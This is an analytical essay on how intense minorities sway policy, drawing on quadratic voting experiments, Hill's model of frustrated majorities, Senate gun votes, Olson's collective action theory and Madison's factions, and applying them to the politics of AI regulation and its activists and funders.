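*Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey experiment that provides a better comparison. In February 2016, the researchers asked registered American voters about ten proposals, including a higher minimum wage and a ban on abortion. They randomly assigned people to a standard seven-point scale (1,095 respondents), quadratic voting with 100 hypothetical credits (1,048), or the scale followed by quadratic voting (1,055).

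Completion rates were similar, at 68 percent for the scale and 65 percent for each of the other groups. People who used only quadratic voting spent 132 seconds on the questions, compared with 102 for those who used only the scale, and changed their answers about five times instead of once. They also gave fewer extreme answers. This is partly built into the method, because ten votes on one proposal use up all 100 credits, while someone who cares equally about all ten proposals can cast only about three votes on each. So it isn't good evidence that people's opinions are more moderate than they appear in ordinary surveys. The longer time and extra revisions are better evidence that the budget made people weigh issues against each other, although no real decision depended on their answers.

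Casella and Macé also describe a laboratory experiment by Goeree and Zhang in which a closely related system produced better outcomes than majority rule. People with moderate preferences bought too many votes and people with extreme preferences bought too few, but after trying the system, 90 percent of the groups chose it over majority rule.

### Money, collusion and mistaken beliefs

The original version of quadratic voting used real money, which gives rich people an advantage. If a dollar mattered more than twice as much to each of the forty as to each of the sixty, the forty would lose despite caring more. Because the cost rises with the square of the number of votes, a hundred times the money buys only ten times the votes, but this reduces the advantage without removing it. The usual response is to give everyone the same number of credits and not let anyone buy more. Lalley and Weyl's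 2018 version does this, and they accept that using real money may be unjust when wealth is unequal.

Giving every voter the same number of credits doesn't prevent collusion. One person needs a million credits to cast 1,000 votes on an issue, while a thousand people casting one vote each need only 1,000 in total. Casella and Macé give a smaller example of two voters who agree on two issues but care about different ones. Each plans to spend 4 credits to cast two votes on her favorite. If each instead casts one vote on each issue, both issues still get two votes and each voter saves 2 credits.

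Lalley and Weyl reply that collusion seldom causes more than a small loss in the cases Weyl has analyzed. A secret ballot should also help, because nobody can check whether a partner kept the deal. But people who already know and trust each other can collude more easily than strangers, so a well-organized group may get extra votes without caring more than anyone else.

People can also be wrong about how much their votes matter. If someone values winning at 1,000 credits and each vote has a one in 100,000 chance of changing the result, then under the formula she should buy 0.005 of a vote. It's hard to believe anyone would do this calculation. Kaplow and Kominers (2017), in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?*, argue that social and psychological forces would mostly determine how people vote. Casella and Macé answer that voters needn't calculate correctly, so long as they all behave as if each extra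 vote had the same effect. But the forty lose if they think a vote is less than half as likely to matter as the sixty think it is.

Mistakes about the stakes themselves are harder to deal with. Suppose the forty believe they will lose 3 units each if A fails, but would really lose only 1. Quadratic voting passes A, causing a loss of 60 units to avoid a loss of 40, while a show of hands would have rejected it. Ordinary voting counts mistaken people too, but it doesn't give them extra votes for being alarmed. Having to spend credits on votes may make people think harder, as it seems to have done in Quarfoot and colleagues' survey. However, people can't learn what a policy will do by thinking about how to divide 100 credits.

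Lalley and Weyl themselves call high-stakes political uses speculative and advise against them without more small-scale trials.

### A fixed and equal budget

Storable votes and quadratic voting with credits both give everyone the same fixed budget. Legislators who trade votes have a similar budget, since each has one vote per bill. Using more of the budget on one issue leaves less for the others, so people's choices show their priorities. Those choices can be compared between people because everyone has the same budget.

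Apart from the vote itself, ordinary politics doesn't give people equal influence or make them give up influence on one issue to gain it on another. Someone with free weekends can go to many protests that someone who works weekends can't. A rich donor can give $10,000 to a campaign on one issue and the same to a campaign on another, and still have as much say as before on everything else. When a legislator hears from both the donor and a worker who gave up a day's pay to attend a hearing, she can't tell from the size of the donation which of them cares more.

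## How single-issue voters outweigh a larger group that cares less

A legislator who wants to keep her seat mainly needs to know how many votes she would gain or lose by taking each side of an issue. She can get by without knowing how much anybody cares about it. Single-issue voters will change candidates over one issue alone, so a small group with many of them can matter more to her than a large group with few.

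Suppose 10 percent of voters oppose a bill, 60 percent support it, and the other 30 percent have no view. Among the opponents, 30 percent would vote for whichever candidate agreed with them about the bill. Only 2 percent of the supporters would do the same. If the legislator opposes the bill, then as a share of all voters:

Gain = 10% × 30% = 3 points

Loss = 60% × 2% = 1.2 points

Suppose 60 percent of voters support a bill and 10 percent oppose it, but only 2 percent of the supporters would switch their vote over it, compared with 30 percent of the opponents. Those switchers make up 1.2 percent and 3 percent of the electorate, so a politician comes out 1.8 points ahead by opposing the bill. The two sides balance if 5 percent of the supporters would switch, and above that rate she does better with the majority.

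Strong feeling counts here only if it can change whether or how someone votes. A lifelong Democrat who would go to jail over the bill, but would never vote Republican, adds nothing to either total. If he might stay home, he counts for half as much as someone who would switch parties, because his candidate loses a vote but her opponent doesn't gain one.

### Candidates who want only votes

In *Frustrated Majorities*, Hill (2022) turned this idea into a theory of elections. Other explanations for unpopular policies rely on ignorant voters, campaign money or politicians who misread the public. Hill wanted to know whether a majority could lose without any of these, so he assumed that candidates know which side everyone is on and care only about votes.

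Hill's article *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action* (2022) includes a version of his model with two candidates and three voters. Two voters want a policy and the third wants the opposite. Getting the policy they want is worth 1 unit to a mild voter and, say, 6 to an intense one. Each vote also depends on everything else about the candidates, which Hill represents as a random number, here between −10 and 10.

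If both candidates take the same position, each can expect 1.5 votes out of three. Now suppose the third voter is intense, the other two are mild, and only candidate A sides with the third voter. That voter has an 80 percent chance of supporting A and each of the others has a 45 percent chance, so A can expect 0.80 + 0.45 + 0.45 = 1.70 votes. If one of the majority voters is intense too, her chance of supporting A drops to 20 percent, and A can expect only 1.45 votes, fewer than if both candidates had taken the same position.

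In general, to outweigh the other two voters, the minority voter has to care at least as much as both combined. Adding up intensities directly gives the same threshold, so Hill's candidates end up weighing intensity in a way Dahl thought no constitutional or procedural rule could. They do so only because every vote is uncertain and the intense voter's is easier to sway.

But candidate B can make the same calculation as A, so both end up siding with the minority. The majority then has nobody to vote for on that issue, and the election result can't show what the public thinks about it.

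Hill's measure of intensity is also closer to salience, because it compares the policy with the other things that affect a person's vote. In a review of *Frustrated Majorities*, Goidel, Davis and Gåddie (2023) criticized him for blurring intensity and salience.

### Paying to be believed

Candidates can't directly observe how strongly voters care about an issue, and voters who care only mildly have a reason to exaggerate. In Hill's model, intense voters show how strongly they care by putting time, effort or money into the issue before the election, such as by volunteering, donating or going to meetings.

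Suppose each voter has a 25 percent chance of being intense. The chance that both majority voters are mild is then 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 percent. A mild minority voter who pretended to be intense would have that chance of gaining 1 unit, which is worth 0.56 units on average. If she must give up 0.56 units to act, she gains nothing by pretending. The same chance is worth 3.38 units to an intense minority voter, so she acts. Intense majority voters also act, because staying quiet would risk letting the minority win.

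This works less well in a large electorate, where each person can leave the effort to others. Hill gets around this by assuming that candidates consider a group intense only if every member acts, so one person's inaction would defeat the whole group's effort. That's hard to believe of a group with millions of members. In practice, organizations do much of the work of getting people to act when no one person's absence would be noticed.

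Hill also argues that unequal wealth needn't distort the signal, because what counts is how much the person sacrifices. A billionaire would have to give far more than $1,000 to show that he cares. This is right if candidates judge donations by the donor's sacrifice, but a candidate who needs money for advertising will probably care more about the amount. Goidel and colleagues asked how anyone should compare a donation with an email, and what to conclude about people who can't afford the cost.

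### When a frustrated majority might be defensible

Hill defends these outcomes on the basis of total benefit. The majority always does worse when voters can signal, because it sometimes loses and sometimes has to spend effort to avoid losing. But the minority can still gain more than the majority loses. Hill calculates that signaling raises total benefit in his three-voter model only if intense voters care more than five times as much as mild ones.

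Candidates side with the minority at a ratio of two, but the number here is five because it includes what voters lose by signaling. In the version where intense voters are fairly rare, the minority prevails only when it is intense and both majority voters are mild. The two majority voters then lose a total of 2 units. Voters on both sides also lose units by signaling, often without changing anything, and these losses average 3 units for each time the minority prevails, so the minority's gain has to cover 5 units in total.

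Between two and five, then, candidates would side with the minority even though people would be better off in total if nobody could signal. In his *Response to Kirby Goidel, Nicholas T. Davis, and Keith Gaddie's Review* (2023), Hill wrote that he doesn't necessarily think frustrated majorities are a good thing. He added that the minority's benefit would have to be even larger if signaling harmed other people, as when a protest turns violent.

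Like quadratic voting, the calculation assumes the minority has as much at stake as it says. Even when the total rises, the minority has no mandate, because most people still wanted the opposite.

Hill's chapter *Politicians Side with Intense Minorities* includes two American cases as evidence. In the early 2000s, majorities supported federal funding for embryonic stem cell research, but federal policy stayed strict for most of the decade. In the other case, Congress passed no new gun regulation after the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut.

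The stem-cell case fits the theory awkwardly. Congress twice passed bills to loosen the policy, and President George W. Bush vetoed both in his second term, when he couldn't run again. He may have been thinking of his party's voters, or he may have believed in the policy. Goidel and colleagues questioned more broadly whether anyone can measure intensity well enough to predict when majorities will lose, instead of explaining it afterwards.

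### Senators close to re-election

*The Tyranny of the Single Minded* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2019) tested the prediction that a senator who disagrees with a strong single-issue minority will vote as she likes early in her term and side with the minority as the election approaches. The prediction is based on the assumption that voters remember recent decisions better than old ones.

The U.S. Senate is a good place to look for this because some members are close to an election at any given vote while others are years away. Senators serve six-year terms, and about a third of them face election every two years. Bouton and colleagues used lists of important votes from Gun Owners of America, the League of Conservation Voters and the National Right to Life Committee. They compared senators in the last two years of a term with those in the first four, and compared individual senators with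 themselves at different times.

| Issue | Votes studied | Change in the last two years of a term |
|---|---|---|
| Guns | 15 (1994–2012) | Democrats 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to vote pro-gun; no clear change among Republicans |
| Environment | 397 (1971–2012) | Republicans 1.3 to 2.2 points more likely to vote pro-environment; no clear change among Democrats |
| Reproductive rights | 51 (1997–2012) | No clear change in either party |

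Near an election, Democrats cast roughly one extra pro-gun vote for every ten to fourteen votes on guns. Tom Harkin, a Democrat from Iowa, voted pro-gun only once in the period studied, in 2008, on the only gun vote that fell in the last two years of one of his terms. The effect on environmental votes is much smaller.

Bouton and colleagues attributed the abortion result to committed single-issue voters on both sides, because a senator who moved towards one camp would lose about as many votes as she gained. This is plausible, but senators might also have firm convictions about abortion, or worry about losing a primary. Republicans and Democrats were about 72 percentage points apart on these votes, so few senators may have been open to switching sides.

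If re-election is the motive, senators who are retiring or hold very safe seats shouldn't change, and Bouton and colleagues found no clear change in either group. But the gun data included only 14 senators in each group, and the estimates for them are imprecise. The researchers also used subscriptions to two gun magazines to measure the size of each state's pro-gun minority. As predicted, Democrats shifted only in states where that minority was medium-sized. A tiny minority isn't worth courting, and senators may side with a very large one throughout their terms.

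That last possibility means the 7 to 10 points could understate the minority's influence, since a senator who votes pro-gun for all six years shows no change. But the study measures only senators' behavior, and senators may have overestimated how many voters would punish them. Goidel and colleagues note that politicians often misjudge public opinion, partly because they infer it from the people who contact them.

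### American gun policy

A gunman killed twenty children and six staff members at Sandy Hook in December 2012. Polls found that about 90 percent of Americans favored wider background checks on gun buyers, but an amendment to expand them failed in the Senate the following April. President Barack Obama blamed a difference in focus, saying that opponents "make sure to stay focused on this one issue during election time". *The U.S. Senate's failure to pass gun control legislation* (2013), by Bouton and colleagues, explains this "gun-control paradox" similarly. Each citizen has only one vote to judge a senator on dozens of issues, and most supporters of background checks based theirs on other issues.

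If 30 percent of the 10 percent who opposed the checks would have switched their votes over the issue, they could have moved 3 points of the vote. The 90 percent who supported the checks could have matched that if just one in thirty of them had been willing to switch.

Intensity was only part of the explanation. Senators voted 54 to 46 for the amendment, but it needed 60 votes to pass. Opponents needed only 41 senators to block it, and supermajority rules help minorities that, like them, are defending existing law.

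Money doesn't explain much either. According to Bouton and colleagues, spending on gun lobbying was about 2 percent of spending on finance and insurance lobbying. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the best-known gun-rights group, had about 4 million members and fairly modest finances. It was strong because many members would vote on guns alone, and it could tell them whom to vote against.

Voters can't punish a senator for a vote they never hear about. Hill quotes a member of Congress from a 1978 book by the political scientist Richard Fenno, who said "There isn't one voter in 20,000 who knows my voting record", except on the one thing that affects that voter. Gun-rights groups rate politicians, publicize their votes, and remind them that the groups' members are paying attention.

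Besides lobbying, the NRA runs shooting competitions and safety courses, and it sends new members its magazine *American Rifleman* by default. For many members, owning guns is part of who they are, so they can take a bill as an insult even if it would never affect their own guns. Hill notes that his theory applies to identities as well as policies, with candidates offering rhetoric and symbolic gestures in return. A photograph of a candidate in a duck blind is roughly this kind of gesture.

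Identity can also make gun owners less likely to switch parties, if being a gun owner comes to mean being a Republican. Democrats then have few votes to win by courting gun owners, and Republicans worry about them mainly in primaries. The link between gun ownership and party was looser in the years that Bouton and colleagues studied, when Oregon and Washington had more gun magazine subscriptions per person than Texas and Georgia.

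For a long time, gun control had nothing comparable on its side. Bouton and colleagues cite a 2006 book by Kristin Goss that called gun control a "missing movement". That changed after the Sandy Hook school shooting. Shannon Watts started Moms Demand Action the next day, and in 2014 it became part of Everytown for Gun Safety, with money from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York. Students organized nationwide marches after a 2018 shooting at a high school in Parkland, Florida.

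In June 2022, Congress passed its first major gun-safety law in almost thirty years, which included stricter checks on buyers under 21. Fifteen Republican senators voted for it. Only two were running for re-election that November and four others were retiring, as one would expect if Republicans still feared gun voters. The new groups probably helped, but Congress was also reacting to massacres in Buffalo and Uvalde a few weeks earlier. The law still did not extend background checks to private sales at gun shows and online, which the amendment that the Senate blocked in 2013 would have done.

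### What AI activists would need

Gun-rights groups had voters who would switch their votes over gun policy, a way to tell those voters how politicians had voted, and, for years, little organized opposition. People who want restrictions on AI would need much the same advantages.

Voters concerned about AI could sway elections with smaller numbers in some districts than in others. If 1 percent of a district's voters switched from one candidate to the other over AI, the margin would change by 2 points. That could decide a very close race but not one won by 15 points. Concerned voters who cluster in a few safe districts, or who would vote for the same party anyway, would give most members of Congress little reason to worry.

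The candidates would also have to differ on AI in a way that voters could see. This is harder than it was for guns, because a politician can vote for a ban on sexual deepfakes, oppose licences for powerful AI systems, and truthfully call herself a supporter of regulation. Activists would need recorded votes on specific proposals. They would also have to agree on which votes to count, which is hard when opponents of data centers and supporters of a pause want different things.

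Campaigners' influence also depends on what they ask for. If most people already lean towards stricter rules, campaigners for those rules only have to supply the few voters who make a popular position worth taking, rather than outweigh a majority. Campaigners for a long pause in AI development might have to outweigh one, if that demand turned mild sympathizers into opponents. The industry may not have many single-issue voters of its own, but it can pay for advertisements, which can lose a candidate votes without mentioning AI.

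All of this depends on whether the switchers exist. Ryan and Ehlinger (2023) concluded that issue publics, groups of people who follow one issue closely and let it guide their political choices, are real but smaller than scholars had thought. An issue public for AI could be small and still matter, as the arithmetic for guns shows. But neither they nor Hill nor Bouton and colleagues studied AI, so their work can't show how many votes a candidate would lose over it.

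Polls that ask people how worried they are about AI, or how high they rank it, don't provide that number either. Asking people directly whether they would vote against a candidate over AI comes closer, but they can say yes without ever having to do it. Researchers could instead show people pairs of imaginary candidates, with parties and positions on several issues, and randomly vary where each candidate stands on AI. A politician could use the average change in support to estimate how much her position would help or hurt her, although that change could come from many voters who each care slightly or from a few who care about nothing else. To find the single-issue voters, researchers would have to give each person many such choices and see whether they still followed the AI position when it meant voting against their own party.

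## Intensity from interest and intensity from belief

Hill's model works less well for large groups, whose members can each leave the work to somebody else. The economist Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that this free-riding was the main reason some groups organize and others don't. He claimed that self-interested people in a large group won't act together, even if they would all gain and all agree on what to do. Many social scientists had taken for granted that people with a shared interest would.

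### A million small gains and five large losses

Suppose a rule for AI companies would be worth $50 to each of a million people and would cost each of five companies $10 million. Each side has $50 million at stake. Suppose also that every dollar a side spends on campaigning raises its chance of winning by one in a million.

A member of the public who gives $20 raises her side's chance of winning by 20 in a million. Her expected gain is 0.00002 × $50, or a tenth of a cent. If other people pay for the campaign and it succeeds, she gets her $50 anyway. So she keeps the $20, and so does everyone else. Even if the rule were worth $500 to each person, so that the public had ten times as much at stake as the companies, her expected gain from giving $20 would be only one cent.

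Each company expects to save $10 for every dollar it spends, so it would campaign alone if the other four gave nothing. But small groups still have a milder version of the public's problem. A company has no reason to spend another dollar once that dollar saves it less than a dollar, even if it would save the five companies almost $5 in total. Olson therefore expected small groups to do something, but usually less than would be best for them.

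Olson thought large groups organize only when somebody forces people to join or offers members a separate benefit. The American Legion's lobbyists win payments that go to all veterans, but only members can use its clubs and buy its group insurance. He saw the political power of such an organization as a by-product of the other things it does. The National Rifle Association's magazine and shooting competitions fit this pattern. Campaigns for AI rules have far fewer such benefits to offer.

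### Who pays and who benefits

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their benefits and costs fall on a few people or are spread over many. His four cases, with possible examples from AI, are:

| Benefits | Costs | Wilson's name | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | Spread | Majoritarian politics | AI lessons in every public school |
| Concentrated | Spread | Client politics | Tax breaks for data centers |
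| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest-group politics | Payments from AI companies to publishers for training data |
| Spread | Concentrated | Entrepreneurial politics | Safety tests for the most powerful systems |

*A Framework for Considering Where and How Policy Is Determined*, a University of Utah teaching text based partly on Wilson's work, describes how the cases differ in practice. Parties and candidates fight over majoritarian issues in public. Client politics happens mostly behind the scenes, because the winners lobby and the losers each lose too little to notice. In interest-group politics, opposing groups also bargain out of public view. In entrepreneurial politics, a politician builds a reputation by taking up a popular cause that organized groups oppose.

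AI safety rules seem to belong in the entrepreneurial case, since a few developers would pay for tests that might protect everybody. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the same imbalance, in which technology companies have much more at stake in a new law than each voter does. Scott Wiener, who wrote one of California's AI laws and won a seat in Congress in November 2026, looks like the kind of politician Wilson had in mind. But according to the Utah text, such politics is occasional and short-lived. It often takes a disaster to get the public's attention, and once that attention fades, the regulated industry can regain its influence.

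The costs may be less concentrated than they look, though. If safety tests delay a useful medical system by a year, much of the harm falls on patients, most of whom will never know. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that people lobby against costs that appear in company accounts but don't lobby for benefits that appear in no one's accounts. Harm to future patients doesn't appear in anyone's accounts either. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a Princeton textbook chapter on interest groups, gives future victims of gun violence as an example of people who can't organize because they don't yet know who they are. People who would be killed by an AI accident or saved by a faster-developed drug can't organize for the same reason.

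The Princeton chapter also criticizes Wilson's categories, arguing that costs and benefits are partly a result of politics because influential groups can change who bears the costs. It therefore classifies disputes by which sides have effective organizations. By that standard, AI regulation has moved into interest-group politics, since well-funded political groups now work on both sides. Olson's arithmetic doesn't explain how the side that wants restrictions came to have such groups.

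### Organizing around a belief

Intensity, or strong feeling, is interest-driven when it comes from what a person or firm stands to gain or lose, and belief-driven when it comes from a judgment about what is true or right for everyone. Olson admitted that his theory wasn't much use for explaining groups that campaign on behalf of other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* mentions the American League to Abolish Capital Punishment, whose hundreds of members probably had no personal stake in the death penalty.

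One could say these members contributed in order to feel morally worthy. Olson considered this explanation but didn't think it helped much, because a theory in which every possible action serves some interest can never be wrong. In a footnote, he offered another explanation for utopian movements. If people expect an enormous or infinite benefit, even a tiny share of it, or a tiny increase in its probability, could be worth more than their contribution.

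The same reasoning applies to preventing a catastrophe. Suppose a woman thinks AI may kill everyone, and that giving $1,000 to a campaign would lower the chance by one in a billion. If she counts only her own life and values it at $10 million, her gift is worth one cent to her. If she puts the same value on each of eight billion lives, it is worth $80 million. Concern for other people could therefore explain why she gives, while fear for her own life doesn't.

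Her belief doesn't have to be true for this to work. A man who thinks slower AI development will lead to millions of deaths by delaying cures can do a similar calculation and decide to fund the other side. Belief-driven groups can also organize more easily if one rich person shares the belief, because that person can pay for an office and staff without waiting for a million people to send $20.

### Who has the time

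Even among people who care equally, some find it much easier to take part. In *Voice and Equality* (1995), Sidney Verba, Kay Lehman Schlozman and Henry Brady explained American political activity largely by people's time, money and civic skills, such as writing a persuasive letter or running a meeting. People practise these skills in their jobs, churches and clubs, and better-paid jobs usually offer more practice.

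Suppose 1,000 software engineers and 1,000 warehouse workers are equally worried about AI. If 20 percent of the engineers but only 2 percent of the warehouse workers can take a weekday off and know how to testify at a hearing, a committee may hear from 200 engineers and 20 warehouse workers. A legislator who judges concern by attendance will think the engineers are ten times as worried.

She will also hear more about the engineers' particular worries. If a bill defines powerful systems by the computing power used to train them, people who can follow it are more likely to show up and discuss it. A worker whose manager uses software to time her breaks may care just as much about AI but not know which hearing to attend.

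Organizations have a similar bias. The Princeton chapter reports that a 2006 directory of Washington representatives listed 13,776 organized interests. About 52 percent were corporations, trade associations or professional associations, and 1 percent were unions. These figures show how many separate business voices a legislator might hear, but not how many people each side speaks for, since one union can represent a million workers.

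Inviting more public discussion might not correct this. Shapiro argues in *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy* that people with intense preferences and abundant resources easily take over institutions designed for deliberation. Public consultations on AI run the same risk because, although anyone may comment on a technical proposal, an organization can pay someone to do it.

### Passion, interest and faction

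Madison's definition of a faction in *The Federalist 10* (1787) covers passion as well as interest, so people who organize for a belief can be a faction just as people who organize for money can. He thought the unequal distribution of property was the most common source of factions, but he also listed zeal for different opinions about religion and government.

Madison didn't think interest and belief were easy to separate. He wrote that as long as people's reasoning is connected to their self-love, their opinions and passions will influence each other. Someone who owns shares in an AI company may find the case for rapid progress unusually convincing. Someone whose friends and career are in AI safety may find the case that AI is dangerous convincing for similar reasons, although she earns far less from it.

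Courts don't let people judge their own cases, but Madison pointed out that legislatures do all the time. Creditors and debtors both have representatives who vote on laws about debt. He didn't propose excluding them. Removing the causes of faction would mean either destroying liberty, which he called worse than faction itself, or giving everyone the same opinions and interests, which is impossible.

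Madison worried less about minority factions, because a majority can outvote them. A minority "may clog the administration, it may convulse the society", but it couldn't enact its own program. That is less reassuring when the minority only wants to stop a law from passing. A syndicated report on NDTV Profit, an Indian business news site, notes that opponents of AI regulation can win by blocking or weakening a bill at any one stage, while supporters have to get it through both houses of Congress and past the president.

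### Wanting something and believing something

In *Intense Preferences, Strong Beliefs and Democratic Decision-Making* (1988), Peter Jones asked whether a strong belief should count in the same way as an intense want. Some decisions require people to make a judgment rather than say what they want. People can also want the same thing but disagree about whether a policy will achieve it, or whether the policy is right. Jones questioned whether intensity is relevant to judgments at all. He then examined whether pressure groups, vote trading and point voting (in which people divide a budget of points among issues) can be criticized for treating intense wants and strong beliefs alike.

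Suppose 100 people live below an old dam and have to decide whether to replace it. If ten of them want a new dam because they would enjoy fishing from it, the strength of that wish matters, because their enjoyment is one of the benefits. Now suppose the ten want a new dam because they are certain the old one will burst. The other ninety would hate a flood just as much, but they think the dam is safe. The strength of the ten's fear has no effect on how safe it is.

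If a new dam costs 10 units and would prevent a flood costing 1,000, it is worth building when the old dam has more than a 1 percent chance of bursting. The town needs an inspection to estimate that chance. Giving extra votes to the ten people who are frightened would make the decision depend on how frightened they are.

A belief that AI will cause a catastrophe can be true or false, and how strongly people hold it is not evidence that it is true. Members of PauseAI who expect human extinction don't want anything unusual, since hardly anyone wants to go extinct.

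Still, people who are very sure may be sure because they know more. For a yes-or-no question with a correct answer, voting theorists have worked out how much weight each person should get:

w = log(p/(1 − p))

Here p is the person's chance of being right. The formula assumes that people judge independently, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and both mistakes are equally bad. An engineer who is right 90 percent of the time gets about 5.4 times the weight of someone who is right 60 percent of the time, so she outweighs five such people but not six. Someone who is right half the time gets no weight, however confident she is.

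The formula supports giving experts more weight only to the extent that they are more accurate. Nobody has a track record of predicting whether AI will cause extinction. Researchers can check people's forecasts about nearer events, and may learn a little from them about those people's judgment on extinction. If many campaigners learned the argument from the same few writers, their judgments are not independent, and the number of people repeating it may add very little evidence.

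Moral beliefs are harder to fit into this. An activist may think it is wrong for a company to put strangers at risk without their consent, even if the risk is small, and no forecast can settle whether that is right. But other people have strong moral beliefs too, including that it is wrong to delay cures for the sick, and favouring whoever feels most certain would be an odd way to choose between them. Being overruled on a moral question may cause real distress, which counts as a harm but is not evidence that the decision is wrong.

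Ordinary voting doesn't separate wants from judgments either. *Unveiling the Vote* distinguishes the ideal of voting for what one prefers from the ideal of voting for what one judges best, and cites some evidence that people often vote for what they judge best even in a secret ballot. Jones's objection would then apply to many ordinary voters as well as to activists. A strong belief seems to deserve a hearing, because the person who holds it may have noticed something others missed. Once others have heard her reasons, they should judge those reasons and needn't give them extra weight because she is upset.

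### Motives in the AI dispute

Workers and artists have a better claim to extra weight for the intensity of their concern, because many of them are describing their own losses. An illustrator who has lost half her commissions is a good witness to how that has affected her life. Hollywood writers gave up pay to strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI, and their contract now limits how studios can use AI in writing scripts. The writers' losses can be compared, at least roughly, with the studios' gains, and the two sides could bargain over them.

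Besides worrying about their income, many artists believe that companies had no right to train AI on their work without permission. But an illustrator can believe this and still dismiss talk of extinction as advertising for AI. If she marches beside somebody from PauseAI, the organizers may count them as two supporters of restrictions, although neither accepts the other's main reason.

Professionals' interests can also conflict with the public's. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central AI regulator would give powerful interest groups a place to lobby for rules that slow the technology down. One of its examples is a requirement that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with that profession's work. Such a rule could protect patients or clients from mistakes, but it would also guarantee work for the reviewers,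 and their support for it wouldn't show which effect was larger.

Investors in AI companies have an interest in fewer restrictions, since delays could reduce the value of their shares. Some clearly also believe that restrictions do harm. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a backer of Leading the Future, wrote in a 2023 manifesto that slowing AI would cost lives that the technology could have saved. He probably says this partly because he owns shares in AI companies and bought them partly because he believes it, but an outsider can't tell how much each reason contributes.

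The *Framework for the Private Governance* accepts that interest groups have a legitimate right to lobby, but argues that a single regulator would give them too much power over a technology with many uses. This argument doesn't depend on any investor's profits, so someone with no investments could hold it. It is lazy to dismiss every opponent of regulation as a mouthpiece for the industry or every supporter as a crank.

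Some employees of AI companies argue against their own financial interest. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, even though refusing put at risk equity he valued at about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take back former employees' vested equity, but his willingness to lose it is strong evidence that he believes his warnings about the pace of AI.

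More recently, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed out of a planned second donation to Leading the Future after what NDTV Profit describes as massive pushback from OpenAI employees. Many of these employees own equity and might have gained from looser rules. But they may have objected to the group's tactics or worried about their company's reputation, so their protest doesn't show that they all wanted slower development.

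Owning equity in an AI company doesn't always give someone a reason to oppose a slowdown. An employee of a leading company might lose little from a slowdown that applied to every competitor, and could even gain if it protected her company's lead. People who are already rich can also afford to give up more. Sacrifices are good evidence of sincerity, but you need to know something about a person's finances to tell whether they have made one.

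### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how people with opposite motives can support the same law. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban liquor sales on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, benefited from the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers could quietly help pay for the politicians' campaigns without having to talk to the Baptists.

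Critics of AI regulation often cast safety activists as the Baptists and large AI companies as the bootleggers. The suspicion builds on the economist George Stigler's claim that industries acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. Industries can do this without bribes. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) points to companies' greater expertise, the movement of staff between companies and regulators, and companies' power over which questions regulators consider. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, Wilson thought this sort of theory misguided and sent students to test it by studying real agencies.

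In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture and blamed it for state rules that he said were damaging startups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that harming startups would make no sense because they were among the company's most important customers. He also pointed out that Anthropic had supported protections for smaller developers in a California AI law.

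The economic mechanism behind the charge is real. A rule that costs every company $5 million a year takes 0.05 percent of revenue from a company that earns $10 billion and 25 percent from one that earns $20 million. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study by Frey and Presidente which found that the European Union's data-protection law cut technology companies' profits by about 2.1 percent without reducing their sales, and that smaller companies bore a disproportionate share. Other researchers found that websites moved towards larger technology suppliers after the law took effect in 2018.

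But the EU drafted that law to protect people's rights. Large companies can gain on their rivals from a law they neither wrote nor wanted, so even if Anthropic benefits from a rule, that wouldn't prove it supported the rule for that reason. The company's choice of which rules to support offers some evidence of its motives. The California law reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it would be odd for a company trying to crush startups to support it.

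Anthropic could still have self-interested motives. Rules could cost its large competitors more if they had done less safety work, and a reputation for caution might attract business customers. If Anthropic supported a rule that hurt it more than its rivals, the bootlegger explanation would look much less plausible.

Yandle's story also fits the campaign against regulation. People who sincerely expect AI to cure diseases, or who distrust government power, make the public argument, and investors supply the money. NDTV Profit notes that most of the funding on both sides is tech money, and that both groups openly promote AI. Since each side has some bootleggers and some Baptists, pointing out the other side's bootleggers does little to settle who is right.

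### Conviction and compromise

People who act from interest may be easier to bargain with than people who act from belief. A publisher that objects to unpaid use of its articles might accept a large enough payment. If somebody thinks building a more powerful AI system is wrong, offering her money may only insult her.

*Reconsidering Moral Issues in Politics* (2014), by Timothy Ryan, proposes treating moral conviction as one dimension of attitude strength, rather than dividing issues into moral and non-moral ones. On this view, two people can take the same side on taxes, one seeing it as a matter of right and wrong and the other as a matter of what works. In three studies reported in *No Compromise* (2017), Ryan found that people with more moralized attitudes, on economic as well as social issues, were more likely to oppose compromises, punish politicians who made them, and give up material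 gains.

Ryan's studies weren't about AI, but they suggest a problem for politicians who try to settle the dispute through compromise. A licensing scheme might satisfy most companies and most worried voters while angering committed people on both sides. Those people are also the most likely to write letters, give money and keep raising the issue.

Believing that a catastrophe is possible doesn't by itself rule out compromise, though. Someone who thinks there is a 20 percent chance of disaster should welcome a modest law that reduces it to 15 percent, unless passing that law makes a better one less likely. Refusing to compromise is more natural for someone who believes that taking part in any such bargain is wrong.

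### What motives can show

Knowing a speaker's motives helps people decide whom to trust when they can't check an argument themselves. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that strict AI rules are needed, and an investor tells her they aren't. She thinks there is a 95 percent chance he would say this if it were true and a 90 percent chance he would say it if it were false. His statement therefore raises her estimate that the rules are unnecessary only to about 51 percent.

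Next, an employee with valuable shares tells her that the rules are needed. She thinks there is a 20 percent chance that such an employee would say this if it were true, and a 5 percent chance if it weren't. Starting again from 50 percent, she should put the chance that the rules are needed at 80 percent.

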